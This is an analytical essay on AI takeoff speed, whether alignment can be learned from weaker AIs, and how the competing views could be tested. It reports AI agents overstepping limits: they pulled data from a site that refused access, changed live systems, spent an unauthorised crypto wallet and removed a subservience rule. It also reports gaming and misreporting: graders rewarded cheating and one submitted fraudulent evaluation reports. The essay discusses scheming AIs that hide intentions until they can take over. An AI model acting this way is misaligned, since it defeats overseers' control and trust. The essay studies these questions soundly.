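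Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes a similar criticism in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), calling the book's view "binary". He expects different skills to pass human level at different times, while people use AI to strengthen their defences and their safety research. If alignment fails, he expects a series of increasingly large failures, which people might explain away, so humanity would have had many chances and missed them all.

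Yudkowsky replied that people can learn from a failure they survive, but not when "failure kills the observer". Even if AI moves gradually from survivable failures to fatal ones, methods developed while failure is survivable still have to work once it is fatal.

Another participant in the discussion imagined an AI whose chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only when it believes that chance has reached 23 percent. It seems safe for 22 days, then tries to take over on day 23. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it acts on day 18, when it would probably fail. But if the AI waited for 99 percent, the same trick would make it act when its real chance was 94 percent. The company would also have trouble finding out the AI's threshold or its estimate of its chances.

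A smooth rise in ability can therefore produce an abrupt change in behaviour, and how much warning people get depends on how long the AI waits before trying to escape control. An AI has a reason to try early, even at poor odds, if it expects a successor with different goals to replace it, but it can wait if it expects its successors to share its goals.

Barak finds it unlikely that a model would wait for a later generation to act. He also points out that companies run many copies of each model, so some would probably get caught. If each of 3,000 copies had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught, there would be a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. But copies of the same model are far from independent, because they share the same parameters and tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Barak's point is stronger for models from different companies.

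New models also arrive in steps. If the company in the example released one every 60 days, the chance of a successful takeover might jump from 10 to 70 percent from one model to the next. People would have little opportunity to see a weak attempt fail.

Collier is therefore wrong that continuous progress guarantees several tries at controlling an AI that could overpower humanity. But she has a good case against the book's near-certainty that everyone would die. The argument establishes that the last step is untested, but not how likely it is to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention that engineers who understand a problem well sometimes succeed on the first try, as some designers of space probes have. The odds depend on how much researchers can learn before that step.

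### What weaker AIs can teach

Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejects. For example, researchers can create small models of alignment failures and study AIs that behave well only to deceive their developers. If researchers solved deception, they could see and study the other problems.

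Christiano worries more about institutions, since companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, and nothing forces them to solve it in time.

Christiano also doubts that AIs could hide their abilities for long, because training would select against any that failed to do impressive work. This argument gives less reason to rule out hidden goals, since he also says that an AI with almost any goal might do well in training in order to keep its influence.

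In Harms's view, Yudkowsky considers earlier work relevant but insufficient. Harms compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have discovered late. Everything engineers know about spacecraft would help, but they would have time for only one attempt.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asks why studying weaker AIs would not prepare researchers for superintelligence. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods in a world like today's. But he argues that researchers might first spend years working with powerful AIs and watching them do harmful things nobody intended. The book he is discussing, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers almost no explanation of why this would not help. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*,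 a forum post that collects reviewers' objections, quotes an exchange in which Shlegeris asked Yudkowsky whether researchers would really miss something crucial in weaker models even if they looked harder.

Harms suggests that an AI that clearly cannot take over the world may never develop plans to do so, because it would gain nothing from them. The first AI able to win might then also be the first to put much effort into scheming, and even a perfect examination of its predecessors would not have revealed such plans. Harms presents this only as a possibility, and notes that experts disagree about how similar the first dangerous AI will be to current models.

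Ryan Greenblatt gave another reason in the discussion of Barak's essay. If AIs learn to hide their intentions reliably long before they can take over, researchers will be able to study only the ones that are bad at hiding, which may differ from the others in important ways. When a new training method makes the signs of scheming disappear, researchers cannot easily tell whether it has made the AI honest or just more careful. Greenblatt still thinks researchers will probably be able to study AIs that scheme, but he fears this could easily go badly, especially if an intelligence explosion leaves them very little time.

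The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks this debate leaves out the help AI itself could give. In his review, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he says the first question is whether people can align an AI slightly below human level. If they can, the next is whether people and that AI can together align a slightly better one, and so on up to superintelligence. AI could supply a vast amount of research labour along the way. Christiano similarly expects that AI able to double the pace of AI research would also greatly speed up alignment research, and notes that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

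MacAskill's plan requires each generation of AI to be trustworthy enough to help with the next. If ten generations each had an independent 95 percent chance of turning out well, all ten would do so only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, that would rise to about 90 percent. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a trustworthy AI might make the next one safer, while a deceptive one could help its successor deceive people too. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a smarter successor will probably work differently inside from the AI that researchers studied, so even an honest AI assistant would be relying on an untested theory.

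In a comment on Rob Bensinger's essay *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill asks how anyone can be confident that all the work on AI risk will fall short, including work done with AI's help and in time gained by keeping AIs under guard or making deals with them. He describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 percent, with his own estimates towards the lower end. He supports combining many partial measures, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. One reader replied that small measures would not add up to a delay of decades or to an AI that spared everyone.

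MacAskill's question is fair, and neither Harms's asteroid nor Greenblatt's scenario answers it. They show how earlier work could fail, but not that it almost certainly would. Still, even if MacAskill's lower figures are right, the risk is higher than anyone would tolerate in an aeroplane.

### Nineteen cases

If Barak is right that failures will grow in size, small ones should already be visible. After the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI set up a public page of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. It published six more in September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By 16 October the page listed 19 cases (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

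OpenAI rated two of the four latest cases as critical. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had refused it access. The model carried on despite repeated questions in its written reasoning about whether this was ethical. In the other, a model that was looking up public data changed an organisation's live systems. In a less serious case, a model came across a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and used the money to complete a task. It had considered whether it had permission, and concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

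These cases support Barak in several ways. The harm was limited, and the models often wrote down their doubts. OpenAI also responded by blocking models from the live internet during training and testing, and by extending its monitoring to all such work.

But people can learn from small failures only if they find them before the larger ones. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. A model used the wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September, the same month it released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

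The list can't include any case that an agent successfully concealed, so it provides little evidence about Greenblatt's worry. Most of the incidents Forlini describes don't look like attempts to gain power, although in one of the September cases an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". The models mostly seem to have been too determined to finish the tasks people had set them. The faults of such an AI are fairly easy to see, whereas the critical-try argument concerns an AI that behaves well until it can win.

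Training might turn the first kind of AI into the second. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, thinks automated graders may have rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating. When a grader misses the cheating, he says, the model still gets the reward, which makes it more likely to cheat again. If graders catch only clumsy cheating, training favours cheating that is harder to detect. Graders may also be unreliable in other ways, since in the most recent of the 19 cases, one tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

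Harms wrote in 2025 that developers were already noticing a steady trickle of warning signs, but that the signs were not blatant enough to make most of them change course. That still looks accurate, although the signs have become clearer. Kokotajlo, who expects fast but continuous progress, described a much stronger warning in the discussion of Barak's essay. An AI would scheme against its company, take over a data centre or win the trust of the company's leaders, and then get caught. If this happened repeatedly before any AI could succeed, he thinks people would have several opportunities to learn how to control AIs at that level, but he expects progress to be too fast for that.

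### Handing over control

People could also lose control without any AI making a dramatic attempt to take it. Barak extends the example of Bob to many generations, which do the work of an intern, then a senior employee, and eventually perhaps a mayor or provincial governor. He thinks AI could become so deeply built into infrastructure that if every system turned malicious at once, the damage might reach the scale of human extinction. Shlegeris thinks people might deliberately or accidentally give up control to AIs well short of superintelligence.

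A city could let AI run its traffic lights, then its power grid, then its hospitals. After each step, the city could return the work to human staff within a month. Ten years later, those staff have retired, no one has trained replacements, and switching the AI off would leave the city without power. No single decision was irreversible, and even in hindsight the residents could not say on which day they lost control.

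A gradual transfer of control could also make a sudden takeover possible, because an AI built into every power grid would need much less ability to defeat people than one confined to a laboratory. Christiano expects gradual progress, but he also says there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt "coup", with little opportunity for resistance.

In September 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith published Naam's case against an imminent intelligence explosion. By November he had become increasingly sceptical that this was the right discussion to have. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow or pause AI progress to prevent an explosion.

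The arguments about control partly support him. Yudkowsky and Soares's critical try does not require an intelligence explosion. A city could also become unable to run its own power grid without one, and OpenAI's agents misbehaved in 2026 without one. A safety policy that took effect only when AI began to improve itself rapidly could come too late in all of these cases.

An intelligence explosion would still matter a great deal because it would leave less time between a revealing failure and the first AI able to escape human control. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI does all AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year. At that rate, if a company took three months to discover what its agents had done, AI would have advanced as much as it now does in nine to fifteen months.

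## Whether either view can be tested

An AI that behaves well only until it can overpower humans would, until then, look the same as an AI that people can trust. Critics say this makes Yudkowsky and Soares's theory impossible to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this argument in reply to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all valuable work.

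They think a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should predict something about today's AIs, though they do not ask for evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence, since nobody could supply it. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*, a later forum post, accepts this point.

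Barnett and his co-founders compare the theory to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies fit both generosity and a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in the plan without specific evidence of it. The founders apply the same reasoning to the millions of friendly conversations people have with AI every day.

The charge also applies to belief in a threshold. Suppose someone believes that AI will improve smoothly up to some level and then take off, but cannot say what the level is. After each year of smooth progress, they can say the threshold is still ahead. Nothing that happens before the takeoff could refute this belief, and by the time of the takeoff it might be too late to act on it.

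S.K. replies in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* that no existing model could take over or survive without people. A model would therefore gain nothing by rebelling, S.K. argues, and both theories predict good behaviour. This is a sound answer to anyone who thinks friendly chatbots have refuted Yudkowsky and Soares, but it concedes part of the charge that their view is unfalsifiable, because behaviour that both theories predict cannot support either.

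The two sides also disagree about what models' bad behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of "alien drives" in cases where models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the cases fit human drives better. S.K. points to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which developed a fascination with spirals that is hard to explain as a human drive. Both sides are interpreting behaviour they already knew about, and neither had said beforehand what would count as alien.

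Many of the replies to a copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum were about money, which doesn't affect whether the essay's charge of unfalsifiability is correct. Some readers distrusted the essay because its writers would profit from faster AI, while others noted that Yudkowsky's salary depends on donors who fear it. Barnett said he had formed his views before he could profit much from them.

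A better defence is that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it, but someone who is almost certain how AI will turn out should usually be able to predict something about the years before. Nobody can say what shape an ice cube will have after ten minutes in a warm room, but anyone who knows enough about ice to be sure it will become a puddle can also predict that it will shrink. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month.

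### The same charge in reverse

People who expect smooth progress can protect their view too, because after a jump they can look for a measure on which it seems gradual. The *Great Eastern*'s lead, for example, shrinks from centuries to little more than a decade when measured against a steeper curve.

With enough measures to choose from, someone can usually find one on which a real jump looks smooth. If a jump has a 10 percent chance of looking smooth on any one measure, and someone checks 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one looks smooth is 88 percent. Choosing the measure before the event avoids this problem.

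Christiano proposed an economic test of takeoff speed, but it may not give a result until very late. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he offered Yudkowsky a bet on economic growth. Yudkowsky could win if, for example, growth reached 50 percent in one year after being below 10 percent the year before. Christiano found it unsatisfying that such a bet would not pay out until right before the end.

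### Weak evidence is still evidence

A claim that no observation could ever refute is different from a claim that the existing evidence barely touches. Suppose the threshold view gives next year a 70 percent chance of smooth progress, and the rival view gives it 95 percent. Someone who starts out thinking the two views equally likely then sees a smooth year. The chance that the threshold view is right becomes

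0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 0.42.

The year has counted against the threshold view, but only a little. If both views keep making the same forecast, the evidence builds up.

| What happens | Chance that the threshold view is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One smooth year | 42% |
| Two smooth years | 35% |
| Five smooth years | 18% |
| Ten smooth years | 5% |
| A jump in the first year | 86% |

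One jump would move opinion much further than one smooth year, because the view that there is no threshold gave a jump only a 5 percent chance. The threshold view becomes untestable in practice only if its supporters refuse to give numbers or later change the ones they gave. If they say after each smooth year that they had thought it 95 percent likely, the probability that their view is right stays at 50 percent.

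In the table, a jump is equally likely every year, but a threshold might instead lie at a particular level of ability. Suppose a threshold has a 50 percent chance of existing and, if it exists, is equally likely to fall in any of the next 20 doublings of AI's time horizon. After 15 doublings without a jump, which would take four or five years at the recent pace, the chance that it exists has fallen to 20 percent. But it could now fall in only five doublings, so the chance of crossing it in the next one has risen from 2.5 to 4 percent. A reasonable person could therefore come to doubt that there is a threshold and still worry more about the next model.

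### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano did make one clear pair of forecasts. In November 2021, they discussed whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

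In 2024, Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes formal proofs, solved four of the six International Math Olympiad problems, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model followed the rules for human contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a reader of Christiano's post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

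Yudkowsky had thought an AI winning gold was twice as likely as Christiano had. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand, and had no other evidence, should now favor Yudkowsky's way of forecasting by two to one. If no AI had won gold, that person's confidence in Christiano's way of forecasting should have risen only from 50 to about 52 percent.

Even two to one probably overstates the strength of the evidence. Christiano pointed out that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question, and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way. Yudkowsky's figure implied that he also thought gold was unlikely. One reader of the post believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16 percent. If so, the result favours those people over both men.

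The forecasts were also a poor test of whether progress is continuous. Christiano expects small steps in crowded fields, but few people had been working on automatic theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extend. The result also had a precedent, since AlphaProof had done well a year earlier. Christiano had said beforehand that a bronze or silver medal would not surprise him. Mathematical ability grew faster than he expected, but that does not mean it grew in a single jump.

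He nevertheless said in advance that a gold medal might raise his estimate of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He would see it as a sign that the pace of AI depends on how much effort people put in rather than on slow, steady growth in models. Such a change implies that he thought gold more than twice as likely if a fast takeoff was coming than if it wasn't.

The two also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he would run a similar risk of embarrassment. They found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time to test their views. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky said he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. They included average salaries of $10 million a year for programmers of a certain level, and $10 trillion spent on training one AI model. But Christiano did not expect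 many programmers to earn that much, and he thought such an expensive model would come only after people had faced the main danger from AI. Each man had trouble saying what the other's view implied.

### Older forecasts

Other forecasts have mixed records. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to stay weak below a threshold and then rise extremely fast. Since then, AI has become valuable to companies and begun to speed up their research without that rise. This is some evidence against his forecast, although he could answer that it was about what an AI could do for itself, and that most progress so far has come from people and chips. Barnett and colleagues add that he and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would get models as capable as today's to behave in a friendly way.

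Hanson predicted what makes a system capable more accurately than Yudkowsky did, but was less accurate on timing. METR's findings soon weakened part of the case made by Naam, a more recent sceptic, but his main forecast, that the feedback will not sustain itself, is still unresolved.

Economic growth so far fits both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. World output is still growing at its ordinary pace, as Yudkowsky expects it to until AI escapes human control. Christiano expects an economic boom, but he did not say it would have started by 2026.

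In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues forecast that the most plausible risks from AI were those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating to earn a reward. OpenAI's 19 incidents mostly fit that description, since the agents seemed too determined to finish their tasks. Barnett and colleagues also expect AIs to spend a long time in a middle range where, like Microsoft, they are hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. People could notice and correct problems during that time. This second forecast has not been tested, because no known AI has reached that range.

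### What researchers say would change their minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers what they expected and what evidence would change their view. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven interviewees worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from nonprofits and the rest of industry.

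Twenty of the 25 researchers called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

A few described something like a threshold. One researcher at a leading company spoke of a "bootstrapping level", which a model reaches when it can judge its own answers well enough to improve without waiting for people. Another researcher at a leading company objected that some people expect self-improvement to suddenly start working one day, while to him "it seems much more gradual".

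The interviewees gave several explanations for the split between companies and universities. Company staff had watched earlier objections to AI progress fail. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and some feared that talk of an intelligence explosion would make them look like cranks. Believers also tend to join the companies, which have a financial reason to exaggerate.

The study cannot show how common each opinion is. Only 14 percent of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. One researcher developed the categories alone, and an AI model sorted many of the answers into them. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as a process that becomes self-sustaining "past a certain point", so participants who accepted the term accepted a definition that already included a threshold.

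The study is more useful for its list of milestones, because the interviewees named them before knowing what would happen. Some can already be compared with events:

- **Longer tasks.** One company researcher expected the time horizon to double every four months and thought 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away. That would mean spring 2027, and the horizon has since grown at about the expected pace.
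- **Better training methods.** A PhD student expected AI to find ways of making the first stage of training significantly more efficient within one or two years. After one year, the best result in Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a new training method was 15 percent of a human method's gain.
- **Faster researchers.** A researcher at a nonprofit suggested watching for a tenfold increase in AI researchers' productivity. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic is about that high, but Kwa's for help with code alone is 2.5.

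The interviewers also asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues that can soon be tested. As Field and colleagues summarise it, AI starts 2027 doing research tasks under human direction and reaches superintelligence within the year. The starting point looks roughly right, since Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research under supervision in August 2026. If AI is still doing research tasks under human direction at the end of 2027, the scenario will have been wrong about the speed, but a slower takeoff would remain possible.

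### Observations that would count against each view

Several things could happen before any takeoff that would make one view less likely.

| Observation | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| AI comes to lead nearly all of a company's research, but progress speeds up only a little | A sharp threshold for self-improvement |
| Each gain in AI ability speeds up research by less than the last, over several generations of models | The claim that AI research is approaching self-sustaining acceleration |
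| World output doubles in four years while people still control AI | Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth until the end |
| Models try to escape control, each more skilfully than the last, and people keep catching them | The claim that weaker AI gives little usable warning |
| A model arrives three years ahead of a trend chosen beforehand, with no matching rise in compute | Christiano's claim that crowded fields advance in small steps |
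| One new ability, such as long-term memory, suddenly makes a model far better at almost everything | The expectation that overall ability grows smoothly because skills arrive at different times |
| AI does most AI research while the world economy grows at its usual rate | Christiano's expectation that AI will transform the economy before the most powerful systems exist |

None of these tests would be decisive. If AI led 90 percent of research and little changed, a supporter of the threshold view could say the last 10 percent was holding back progress. That might be true, so both sides would have to agree beforehand on how much automation is enough to test the view. The economy could also lag behind the technology for a few years because companies are slow to change.

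The test of a three-year lead is easier to make precise. The best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a model three years ahead would score about 42 points above the trend line. Claude Fable 5.2's lead in November 2026 was only about five months.

But a precise test can measure the wrong thing. A forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a warning line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger it stands for. In March 2026, someone might have proposed that a rise from 1 to 90 percent within a year on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, would prove the threshold view. The rise came within six months, helped by a change in the software around the model, and no takeoff followed. Several measures, all chosen in advance, would be less likely to mislead than one.

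The most direct test would be to measure the strength of the feedback in AI research, much as Fermi's team used indium foil to track a growing pile. One interviewee proposed measuring how much AI speeds up researchers inside the leading companies. METR has begun to do this at Anthropic, but the company withheld much of the evidence. Outsiders may also have less access to the AI itself. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected companies to release such models publicly.
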